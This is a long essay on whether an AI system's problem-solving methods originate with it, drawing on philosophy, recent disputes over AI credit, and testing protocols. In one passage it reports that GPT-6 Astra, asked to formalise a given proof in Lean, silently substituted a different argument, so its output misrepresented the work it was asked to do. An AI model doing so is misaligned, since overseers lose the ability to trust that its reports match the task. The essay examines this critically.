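Ada Lovelace gave the classic version in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. Libarynth's *The Analytical Engine*, a wiki page, reproduces the passage. The engine, she wrote, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Later writers have turned this into an argument:

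1. A machine does only what people know how to order it to do.
2. If people know how to order a procedure, the procedure is theirs and not the machine's.
3. So no machine has a procedure of its own.

Lovelace was right about the engine, because its operators would have specified every operation on punched cards. She expected it to work with formulas that people already knew or knew how to generate. She also thought it would influence science indirectly, because arranging formulas for the engine would show mathematicians new relations between those formulas.

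But the premise about orders is false of trained networks. Engineers know how to order the training without knowing how to order the procedure it produces. For example, nobody knew how to order a network to do modular addition (adding as on a clock face) with sines and cosines until Nanda and colleagues analyzed a network that had learned to do it.

### Surprise and education

One of Turing's replies to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) was that machines often surprised him. A critic could say this only shows that he hadn't worked out what to expect, and Turing largely agreed. But he thought Lovelace's objection wrongly assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. For example, millions of people know the rules of chess, which settle whether White can force a win, but nobody knows the answer.

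Surprising output is weak evidence that a system's method is its own. The author of a column-addition program can't predict most of the sums it will produce, but she wrote the method. A broken calculator also produces surprising answers. It would be better evidence if the method itself surprised the programmer.

Turing's remarks on learning come closer to this. He suggested building a machine like a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He compared the machine's initial structure to heredity, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected the teacher to know very little about what went on inside the pupil. Engineers now train networks in much this way, except that an optimiser calculates most of the changes instead of trying them at random. If the teacher doesn't know what procedure the pupil has learned,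 the teacher cannot have ordered the pupil to follow it.

### What Wiener and Samuel disagreed about

In 1960, Norbert Wiener argued in *Science* that machines can and do exceed some of their designers' limitations, and that this makes them both effective and dangerous. Samuel's checkers program was one of his examples. Samuel replied in the same journal a few months later that his machine had no will and that, apart from malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seemed to have were the programmer's, or followed from them by rules the programmer had specified.

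Samuel's version of the premise is harder to deny than Lovelace's because it requires only that the procedure follow from what people put in, even if they don't know how to order a machine to carry it out. This is plausible even for a large language model, since the code, data, random starting weights and arithmetic of training together determine the result.

But the conclusion now needs a much less plausible second premise, that whatever follows from what people put in is theirs. Thousands of theorems follow from Euclid's axioms, and Euclid doesn't get credit for all of them. The argument seems to work only because "put in" can mean either what Samuel deliberately supplied or anything that follows from it.

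Wiener was closer to the truth about methods, but Samuel had the better case about goals, because he had set the program's goal himself and learning did not allow the program to change it.

### A test that designers must fail

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci turned Lovelace's objection into a test in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). A system passes if it produces some output through a process it can repeat, rather than a hardware fault, and its designers cannot explain how it produced that output, even with all their knowledge and resources.

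Whether a system passes depends on what counts as an explanation. If it is enough to say that training set the weights and the computer then multiplied the numbers, every network fails, however inventive its output. If the designers have to describe the procedure in terms a person could follow, language models pass all the time, even by getting a sum wrong, since their developers often can't say how the error arose.

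The result would also depend on what the designers know. On the stricter reading, the clock-face network would have passed before Nanda and colleagues analysed it and failed afterwards, although the network had not changed. The test therefore measures how well people understand a system and is a poor guide to what the system has originated.

The engineer Robert Marks of Baylor University is a recent defender of the test. In *Computers can develop creative solutions on their own!*, he rejects the claim in the title, using a simulation from his own research. A swarm of predators (Bullies) hunted a swarm of prey (Dweebs), and an evolutionary algorithm searched for behaviour that would keep the Dweebs alive for as long as possible. In the strategy it found, one Dweeb led the Bullies in circles while the others huddled in a corner, and when that Dweeb died, another took its place. The result surprised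 Marks, but he denies that the algorithm arrived at it independently, because the strategy was among the possible solutions the team had programmed in.

The team had programmed in a range of possible behaviour, and a range can contain a solution that nobody has thought of. Every English novel is a possible arrangement of the alphabet, but the inventors of the alphabet didn't write those novels. Marks's argument is stronger when the range is narrow. If a programmer lists five strategies and the computer picks the best, the strategies are the programmer's.

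Marks says he would be impressed if a simulated walking bug learned to jump a chasm as wide as its body is long without being programmed to. It is hard to see how anything could satisfy him, because the bug can learn to jump only if its simulated legs allow it, and in that case jumping was among the possible solutions all along. A person who learns to jump also relies on legs she did not design.

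### Everything came from human text

A newer version of the argument from origin starts from the training data instead of the code. A language model gets everything it can do from text that people wrote. Nobody owns what they get from the work of others. So nothing a language model does is its own.

The claim about text is roughly right for pretraining but less so for later training. The models that Abdulsalam and colleagues trained learned shortcuts that were not in their pretraining data, though they built these shortcuts from steps that were. AlphaZero learned chess without human games. Still, human writing supplied most of the material for a model such as Claude, so the argument depends mainly on the claim about ownership.

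The usual reply is that this objection would also apply to people. A mathematician learns language from her parents, notation at school and techniques from teachers and papers. If this kept her methods from being her own, no educated person would have methods of their own. Turing made a similar point when he asked who could be certain that their original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching.

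Some critics answer that models need far more text than people do. By one common estimate, a child has heard or read fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while Olmo 3 trained on tens of thousands of times as much. So much training text makes it harder to rule out that a model copied a particular method. But reading more books doesn't make a person's methods any less her own.

A better answer is that people test the techniques they read about on problems they care about, and keep the ones that work. In pretraining, by contrast, the optimiser determines what stays, according to a loss that people chose. On this view, whether a method is the system's own depends on who set the standard for selecting it, not on who produced the material.

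This answer is right about pretraining, where the network judges nothing. It is less convincing about a trained model working on a problem. In August, Claude tried 650 ideas on the Riemann hypothesis and discarded them itself. People shaped the standards it applied, but a mathematician's sense of a good proof also comes largely from her education. The remaining difference is that designers deliberately set a model's standards, whereas no one person designs a human being's. Whether that matters is close to a question philosophers have long debated about people.

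### Frankfurt and Mele on what belongs to a person

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts who both want the drug and will take it. One hates this desire and wishes it did not move him, while the other is content to have it. Frankfurt thought the desire belongs to the willing addict in a way it doesn't belong to the unwilling one. He later added that it makes no difference how a person came to identify with a desire. Philosophers call this a structural account, because ownership depends on how the parts of a mind fit together now.

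Alfred Mele defended a historical account in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). In his example, Ann is a hard-working philosopher who came to value her work over many years. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but more easygoing, until their dean has her brainwashed overnight to give her Ann's values. The two are now alike in structure, but Mele argued that Beth's new values aren't her own in the way Ann's are, because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to assess and revise what she valued.

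Both accounts are about values, which differ from methods. Suppose the brainwashers had instead given Beth a technique for solving differential equations. She could use it, check it, explain it and give it up if she found a better one. It would be odd to deny that she had the technique, though we might say she hadn't earned it. So how someone acquired a method affects whether they deserve credit for it more than whether they have it.

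Mele's account is also a weaker objection to AI systems having methods of their own than it first seems. Brainwashing is objectionable because it bypasses a person's existing judgement. A network with random weights has no judgement to bypass, so pretraining is more like forming a mind than manipulating one. Post-training is closer to Beth's case, since the base model can already assess arguments and the optimiser changes its weights regardless of those assessments. But a base model continues text in the manner of whoever seems to be writing it, so it probably has no settled standards of its own to bypass.

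On Frankfurt's account, by contrast, a method is a system's own only if something in the system endorses the method and affects whether the system keeps using it. Reasoning models often write that an approach isn't working and that they will try another. But Yu and colleagues found that written reasoning sometimes has little effect on the answer, so a passage comparing two methods doesn't prove that the model weighed them.

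### Halina on insight

In *Insightful Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Marta Halina asks whether AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, solves problems creatively by the standards psychologists apply to animals. If a chimpanzee looks at some boxes and a banana hanging out of reach, and then stacks the boxes, it may have tried the solution in its mind first, whereas succeeding after a lot of random fumbling would not be evidence of this.

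Halina argues that AlphaGo has something like this ability to try things out beforehand, because its tree search explores possible continuations before it plays a move. But AlphaGo could only play Go, so it lacks another feature of creative problem solving, which is that an animal can apply the ability to very different tasks.

On this approach, it doesn't matter who supplied the parts. People wrote AlphaGo's search, so it fails the test of origin, but the program still makes choices, at least about moves, because it selects one over others based on where each is likely to lead. Language models in 2026 have the range that AlphaGo lacked. It is less clear how often they try out options before committing to one, except where they do it in writing and the writing affects the result.

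### Which senses need consciousness or agency

A method can be a system's own by origin, which depends on where the procedure came from, or by possession, which depends on whether the weights hold it. Neither sense requires the system to have experiences or plans. The clock-face network's method is its own in both senses, and nobody suspects the network of having either.

Choice requires only a modest kind of agency. The system must have a goal and several options, and its selection must depend on which option serves the goal. A chess program meets these conditions. Someone who thinks a chooser must also understand its reasons as reasons may think this requires consciousness.

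To have self-knowledge, a system must describe its method accurately, and the description must be accurate because of the process it describes, not by luck. An accurate report is not evidence of experience, since an ordinary debugging tool reports a program's internal state correctly without being conscious. If "knowledge" means awareness, then self-knowledge requires consciousness by definition.

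A system can have a method without knowing how that method works. English speakers say "big red ball" and not "red big ball", but few can state the rule they follow. In a 1977 study, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the rightmost pair. When asked why, they talked about quality, and none mentioned position. People are often wrong about their own procedures, so Claude's error about addition can't disqualify it from having a method of its own.

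People who disagree about whether Claude has feelings can still agree about how it adds and who, if anyone, taught it to. Even so, some people hold that nothing can belong to a system without feelings. In 1949, the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, we couldn't be sure that other people think either. Jefferson may still have been right about what matters most in poetry.

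### A pupil, a child and a forgetful model

The four senses come apart in ordinary cases too. Imagine a pupil who learns long division from a teacher, a child who works out the same steps alone, and a language model that devises a method in one conversation and has no trace of it in the next:

| Case | Origin | Possession | Choice | Self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil who learned it from a teacher | No | Yes | Only if she knows another way and has a reason to prefer this one | Usually |
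| Child who rediscovers it | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the child compared it with other ways | Often, though perhaps not in standard terms |
| Model that devises a method in one conversation | Yes, if no one showed it the method | Only while the text is in front of it | Possibly | Only if its description matches what it does |

The pupil and the child may now divide in the same way, make the same mistakes and give the same explanation. Because they differ only in their past, we could not tell where the method came from by examining the procedure alone. The same is true of a network.

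The model is the harder case because its weights don't change during the conversation, so the method exists only in the text that the model has written and can still read. When the conversation ends, the model can no longer use the method. A person who works out a method and forgets it by evening still found it, and the same seems true of the model.

But suppose we gave the model the same problem in ten new conversations and it devised the same method in nine. Its weights would then reliably lead it to the method, which for most purposes is as good as holding the method itself. If it devised the method only once in a thousand conversations, we would hardly say that it had the method. Having a method is a matter of degree, as ability was when researchers compared base models with trained ones.

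The harness can also save the method to a file and insert it into later prompts. The model and its files together would then have the method, though the model alone still wouldn't. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a man with a failing memory who always consults his notebook knows what is written there, much as other people know what they remember. Anyone who accepts this has good reason to accept the same about the file. If developers later train the next version of the model on the saved text, that version will have the method in its weights, but it will have learned it from its predecessor.

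### Who found the enzymes

The origin of an AI system's methods became publicly disputed in September 2026. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a finding from the company's new biology laboratory, made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA.

According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 to examine more closely. One agent noticed a string of short repeated sequences in viruses that infect bacteria, beside a gene for this type of enzyme and a gene for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted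 to edit genes. Nobody yet knows what the newly described system does.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They had not published their findings, but The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mestre had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes. He was also struck that Claude had used data from the same 2022 experiment his group had analysed a year earlier. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

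Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes Mestre as saying that he cannot demonstrate that Anthropic took his work. He sees two possible explanations. Information about his research may have reached the model in training, or people at Anthropic may have contributed more knowledge and direction than the announcement suggests. He considers the second more plausible.

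These explanations would weaken Claude's claim to the finding in different ways. If Claude had trained on Mestre's drafts, it would have been shown the finding, which therefore would not have originated with it. If people had guided it closely, the finding might still have come from the search, but they would have partly chosen where to look and what to count as interesting. The Irish Times notes that the scientists gave the agents five example enzymes and have not described their exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Scripps News that the agents had guidance from people at the top of their fields. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London gave the agents more credit, saying that they had to use their own judgement about what was interesting in the data.

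Both sides may be right. Finkelstein points out that research groups often converge on the same result, and Claude may have independently found what Mestre had already found, as the child rediscovers long division. Mestre would then have priority and the finding would not be new, but it would still be Claude's in the sense that Claude originated it too. The earlier work is a good objection to the word "novel" in Anthropic's title, but a much weaker one to the claim that Claude found the result by itself.

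The model could also have learned about the enzymes without anyone accessing Mestre's conversations. He is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them, and patent applications normally become public after about 18 months. But Anthropic describes Claude's main contribution as linking the enzyme to the repeated RNA sequences and the unknown protein, so it also matters whether the filing mentions those.

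The argument so far has been more about a finding than the method behind it. The agents wrote their own software to look for genes similar to the examples, then examined the most promising candidates. Biologists have long searched for new enzymes by looking for relatives of known ones and studying the neighboring genes. Even if nobody showed Claude the finding, it very probably learned the general approach from the literature. To settle the question of origin, Anthropic would have to let outsiders see the prompts and the agents' records, and search the training data for Mestre's work.

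### Who should get the million dollars

The Clay Mathematics Institute has to answer a similar question about the Riemann hypothesis, for which it offers a $1 million prize. Alpöge steered the work and Claude supplied much of the mathematics. In The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, the institute's president, Martin Bridson, says "We haven't decided" and notes that the rules date from a pre-AI era.

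The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) allows the institute to give a prize to one person or divide it among several solvers or their heirs. The rules make no provision for a machine, but they don't require a solver to have worked without one, so the institute could treat Claude as an instrument and pay Alpöge in full.

The institute could also consider earlier work. The rules call for special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on insights already published, and they allow the award to include those who published earlier work. Grigori Perelman turned down the prize for the Poincaré conjecture in 2010, partly because he thought Richard Hamilton, whose ideas he had built on, deserved as much credit. For the Riemann hypothesis, the earlier work includes an argument that OpenAI's system produced, so the institute may have to consider an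 AI contribution from a second company. If it can't settle the attribution, it may decide to award no prize.

The mathematician Eugenia Cheng denies that such a proof is mathematics. In a passage from The Observer quoted by The Week, she compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement in helicopter technology but would have nothing to do with mountaineering. Helicopter engineers work out how the helicopter will fly, but the people who trained Claude did not work out how to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If they deserve the credit, as the comparison suggests, it is for building something that could help to find a proof, whereas the prize is for the proof itself.

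A prize recipient must also be able to accept money and answer for mistakes. Owning a method in any of the four senses doesn't give a system those abilities. The institute could therefore conclude that much of the argument originated with Claude and still have nobody to pay for that part.

The institute has time to think, because a solution must first appear in a publication that meets its conditions, normally a refereed one, and then win general acceptance over at least two years. International Business Times reports that, as of December 2026, no journal had published a complete version that people could read, so the institute is unlikely to award the prize before the end of 2028.

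## How to test for a method nobody supplied

The dispute over Claude's enzymes is about origin, which is hard to establish after the fact. When an AI system solves a problem in a way its developers did not expect, there are four possible explanations:

| Explanation | What happened | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The training data contained the solution, and the system reproduced it | It fails when details of the problem change |
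| Adaptation | The training data described a method, and the system adjusted it | It copes with changed details, and some document sets out the method |
| Guidance | The prompt, the tools or the people running the system supplied the method or pointed to it | It fails without the hints |
| Invention | The system worked out a procedure that none of these contained | It succeeds without hints, and nobody can find a source |

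Invention doesn't require new steps, as shown by the shortcuts Abdulsalam and colleagues' models learned. There is no sharp line between heavily adjusting a known method and inventing one, and different parts of a result can have different explanations.

A dispute from September 2026 shows how hard it can be to choose between them. One of the Millennium Prize problems is whether solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that they can. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge had been working on related problems for almost a year. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that OpenAI started after hearing rumours of a rival effort and used the same broad approach, which Buckmaster says "almost nobody" was working on.

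Buckmaster and Alpöge had also put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster as saying he asked OpenAI whether its model had access to these drafts or had trained on them. OpenAI told him that it did not look up user data, but did not say whether the model had trained on the drafts.

The model could have recalled the approach if it had trained on the drafts, or someone at OpenAI could have guided the agents by suggesting it. The model could also have adapted published work, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already developed the forcing technique it used. Even a rumour that someone has solved a problem is a small hint, though OpenAI says it tried its model on all the open Millennium problems. Outsiders can't choose between these explanations without seeing the prompts and the training data.

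### Ten Erdős problems that people had already solved

The easiest test is a literature search. Erdős left hundreds of open questions, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". When his website lists a problem as open, it means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves it. GPT-5 had searched the web and found such papers. Weil deleted the post.

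The search tool had supplied the solutions, so the right explanation was a plain form of guidance. GPT-5's search was still useful, because a solution can go unnoticed for decades in a paper that uses different terms or proves the result in passing. The mistake was to treat the word "open" on one person's website as the result of a thorough search.

A literature search can show that a method is old, but not that the system copied it. If the search finds nothing, we know only that competent people looked and did not find the method.

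### Altered versions of known problems

The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* gives a simple example of recall. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT would say that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers. The web is full of the trick question in which both weights are one kilo, and the model gave the answer to that version.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned this kind of change into a systematic test. The researchers generated 50 versions of each of 100 school word problems from GSM8K, a popular collection, with new names and numbers. All 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, though for some the drop was negligible. The researchers suspected contamination, meaning that some of the original problems had been in the training data.

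The researchers also added irrelevant details to math problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such details lowered accuracy by up to 65%, and the researchers concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

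Later work has weakened the evidence from changed names and numbers. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. Their analysis did not count the fifty versions of each question as independent evidence, because a model that struggles with one version will probably struggle with the others. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals. Allowing for that removed the effect in half of the remaining cases, so some models probably had trouble with the harder arithmetic rather than with finding the right steps. The retest did not cover the irrelevant details.

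*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) used the same 100 problems to build 4,473 tests for four models, all at least a year old by then. The stronger models coped well with rewording, misspellings and layout changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash also handled irrelevant context, which still confused GPT-4o mini. But all four did badly when a problem rested on an impossible premise, because they calculated an answer instead of pointing out that the problem had none.

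Recall is a poor explanation for that last mistake, because a newly invented impossible question has no stored answer. It looks more like the system applied a method without checking whether it fit the question.

Altered problems are therefore a good way to separate recall from the other three explanations. Suppose a model gets 90% of the original questions right and 85% of equally hard altered ones. Recall then made the difference on at most about five questions in 100. But adaptation, guidance and invention would all lead to success on altered problems, so this test can't distinguish between those three.

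Developers can also train a model on the altered versions. *Deep Learning with Python* describes a game of "whack-a-mole" in which more than 25,000 people work full time reviewing failures and writing better answers. A model that now answers the steel and feathers question correctly may have learned to compare the weights, or it may have been trained on a corrected answer to that question, so the test works best with changes that nobody has published.

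### Tracing an answer to its training documents

We can also ask which training documents made an answer more likely. The exact way to find out would be to remove one document, train the model again and compare the two models, but nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used an approximation called an influence function:

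$$I(x) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(x).$$

Here $L(x)$ is the loss on document $x$, and $f$ is the log-probability of the model's answer. The gradient $\nabla L(x)$ shows how training on the document would change the weights, and $\nabla f$ shows how changing the weights would affect the answer's log-probability. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply each change in the weights would raise the loss on the rest of the training data.

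With only one weight, these are ordinary numbers. Suppose $\nabla L(x)$ is -2, so raising the weight lowers the document's loss. Suppose also that $H$ is 4 and the answer's log-probability rises by 3 per unit increase in the weight. The influence is then $-3 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times (-2) = 1.5$, which is positive, so giving the document more emphasis in training would make the answer more probable.

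The researchers calculated these scores for 5 million pretraining documents and two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%.

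Answers to some of the mathematical steps appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents, but the documents containing them had less influence. The most influential documents often explained a procedure. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included some that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or in formulas. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even though the numbers differed.

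This is good evidence against recall and for adaptation, at least on these tasks. The models had learned a procedure from documents that described or used it, and they applied it to new numbers. Ruis and colleagues note, however, that a model can memorise test problems that occur often enough in its data.

Tracing could in principle also distinguish adaptation from invention. If a model uses a procedure and none of the influential documents contains it, the model may have worked it out. But Ruis and colleagues could examine only a sample of the pretraining data, and they left out the fine-tuning data. If a single document describes a method and the sample contains one document in a thousand, the search will miss that document 99.9% of the time. The scores are also estimates that treat the model's attention as fixed, so they may miss influence through it.

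Tracing can't detect guidance at all, because a hint in the prompt is not a training document.

### Models trained on text from before a date

Another approach is to train a model only on data from before anyone knew the solution. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it succeeded, it could not have been recalling the finished theory, because no document in its training data could have described it.

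Several groups have begun to build such models. Researchers at the University of Zurich and elsewhere have developed Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946. In 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931.

Talkie's developers tested it on programming in Python, a language that first appeared in 1991. When the prompt included a few example programs, the model could solve some very simple tasks. In one case, the prompt included a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

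The model can't have recalled any Python, so it learned what it needed from the prompt. But letter-shifting ciphers go back to Julius Caesar, and pre-1931 books explain how to undo them. The model therefore probably adapted a known method with help from the examples, which is impressive for a model trained on pre-1931 text but far less than discovering general relativity would be.

A cutoff date is also hard to enforce. A scanned edition of an old book may have a modern introduction, and a library may list a reprint under the date of the original. Later training can bring in modern knowledge too, if a current model writes the examples or scores the answers. Researchers also know what was discovered after the cutoff, and their questions can reveal it. For example, asking a model with a 1911 cutoff whether gravity might be a property of space and time gives away much of the answer.

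We would also learn little from a failure on this kind of test, because far less text survives from before 1931 than today's models are trained on. A weaker test that is easier to run gives an ordinary model problems published after its training ended. The model is then unlikely to recall the exact solution, but it could still adapt an older method, since all of those were in its training data.

### Games without instructions

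*Deep Learning with Python* proposes a way to distinguish a student who understands the subject from one who has memorised old exams: "You give them a brand-new problem." ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, does this with games. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and can take a few actions, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. People can solve all the games. The score also depends on how many actions the player needs, so trying things at random scores poorly.

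When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI, as ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

Context management determines how much of the earlier play the model can still see and in what form. In a long game, a player who loses track of what an action did has to find out again. Both tests used the same weights, so the gap of about 37 points came from the software around the model. That software doesn't contain the rules of the games, but people wrote part of the procedure for remembering them. The 99.9% score therefore reflects the model and its harness together, and 62.7% is the better figure for comparing Astra with other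 models.

Success on ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence against recall of particular solutions, because a model can find out the rules only by playing. Comparing harnesses also gives a rough measure of how much guidance the model received. But the games do not separate adaptation from invention, because a model can discover the rules of a new game without having invented the method it used. Trying each action, seeing what changes and forming a guess is a very old method, and training data describe it in many ways.

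François Chollet, who also created the ARC tests, writes in the textbook that a language model is "helpless" when a problem has no direct equivalent in its training data. That claim is now hard to defend. If the new games counted as equivalent to older ones because they resemble them, almost any problem would have an equivalent, and the claim would no longer predict any failures.

### A checked proof that differed from the written one

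OpenAI released its Navier-Stokes proof as a paper and as a Lean version. Willison quotes the company as saying that an unreleased model found the proof in about 88 hours, and that GPT-6 Astra then took 17 more hours to write and verify the Lean version. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the proof but found the 166-page paper very hard to learn from.

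On 6 October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that the two versions differ. They begin with a much easier case. For $x \ge -1$, the expression

$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

is never negative. They gave Astra a faulty proof that factorised it as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. This can't be right, because at $x = 0$ the original expression is 1 and the factorised one is -1. They asked Astra to write this argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Lean accepted the proof, but the argument that Astra was supposed to translate was still wrong.

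The same thing can happen whenever the only test of success is that Lean accepts the code. The AI system revises its translation until it passes, and can repair a mistake or replace an argument along the way. In another of their examples, Astra replaced a correct written proof with a shorter one.

Bastounis and colleagues describe in detail two differences between the Navier-Stokes paper's proof and the Lean code. One concerns a function $F$ and the solution $N^{-1}F$ of a related equation. The paper claims that a bound on the first $m+4$ derivatives of $F$ gives a bound on the first $m$ derivatives of $N^{-1}F$. The closest statement in the Lean code requires a bound on the first $m+5$ derivatives of $F$, so it is a weaker result.

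The other difference is in a step toward proving that two solutions must be the same. The paper bounds a term involving pressure using only the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean code uses a different argument to reach a bound that also depends on how steeply that difference varies in space.

The researchers do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks that the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI has confirmed the mismatch, which the team noticed only after two weeks of detailed checking.

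"Two distinct proofs" may be too strong. Someone might accept the small loss of an extra derivative to make a formal proof easier. Both differences are in supporting steps, so the main construction could still be the same, but Lean's acceptance of the code doesn't show whether it is.

The mismatch matters for the question of method even if both versions are correct. A checked proof shows that the theorem is true but not how the system found the proof, and here a second model, Astra, wrote the checked version. If a step appears only in the Lean code, it may have come from Astra rather than the model that solved the problem.

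Translating the Lean code back into English would not remove the difficulty, because someone would have to check that translation too. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the unsolvable problem of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. This rules out a procedure that guarantees a faithful translation of every text, but people can still compare one proof with one translation, as these researchers did.

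### A protocol for one invented case

Suppose a model receives 50 factory scheduling problems, each with 12 jobs and four machines, where each job has to visit the machines in its own order. The model finds a schedule close to the best known one in 40 of them. In its written reasoning, it uses a technique the engineers have never seen. It gives each job a "debt" that grows while the job waits. When a machine becomes free, the job with the highest debt goes next, and half of its debt passes to the job behind it.

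The engineers should first check whether the technique produced the schedules. One of them writes it as a short program and runs it on the same 50 problems. If the program gives the model's schedule in 37 of the 40 successes and also fails on most of the other ten problems, the description fits what the model does. If it matches only nine of the 40, the model probably finds its schedules some other way, and the engineers need a better description before they go on.

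**Literature search.** The engineers show the rule to scheduling specialists, without saying where it came from, and ask whether they know it under another name. They also search papers and public code. If someone finds the full rule in an earlier paper, it isn't new, though the model may have rediscovered it. If nobody finds it, the engineers can say only that they know of no earlier description.

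A partial match is more likely. Operating systems have long used a rule called aging, which raises a program's priority the longer it waits. The debt is much the same idea. If nobody has seen the rule for passing on half of the debt before, only that rule could be an invention.

**Reruns without hints.** Suppose the original prompt included the sentence "make sure no job waits too long", and the harness provided web search and a file of notes from earlier sessions. The engineers run 50 new problems with all three in place, then with each one removed separately, then with none of them. They count how many problems the model solves and how often it uses the debt rule.

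A fall from 40 successes out of 50 to 37 may be chance, because a model that succeeds 40 times out of 50 could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere between 67% and 89%. If the count falls to 12 when the sentence is missing, the prompt led the model to the technique. If it falls only when the notes are missing, the engineers have to read the notes. They may find that a person wrote the rule there, or that the model worked it out in an earlier session, in which case they should examine that session instead. If the count stays near 40 throughout, they can set guidance aside as an explanation.

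To test the model on altered cases, the engineers rename the jobs and change the processing times, keeping the numbers about as large as before so that harder arithmetic doesn't distort the result. If the model now solves only eight of 50, it had probably memorised the original problems or ones very close to them. If it still solves about 40, it has a method for problems of this kind.

The testers then add a fifth machine, or let one machine break down halfway through. Success would show that the method covers more than the original type of problem. It also helps to include cases where the short program does badly, such as factories where one job must finish early no matter how much that delays the others. If the model keeps using the debt rule there, it is applying the rule without checking that it fits, but if it switches to another approach and succeeds, it can choose between methods.

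The engineers give the base model 1,000 attempts at each of the 50 problems, with the same limit on length, because a low pass@k after a few attempts could mean the method is either rare or absent. If the debt rule appears in 3% of attempts, pretraining had already supplied it and later training made it more frequent. If it never appears in 50,000 attempts, the base model probably uses it in fewer than about 1 in 17,000 attempts at these problems.

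In that case the rule became usable during post-training. If the fine-tuning examples contain it, a person or another model supplied it. If post-training consisted only of problems and a check on the finished schedule, the model developed the rule while practising. Outsiders can rarely check this, because they would need the developer's base model and training examples.

**Intervention.** A model can write about debts without using them to order the queue, so the engineers stop it mid-problem, change one job's written debt from 40 to zero and let it continue. If the model follows the rule, that job should lose its place in the queue.

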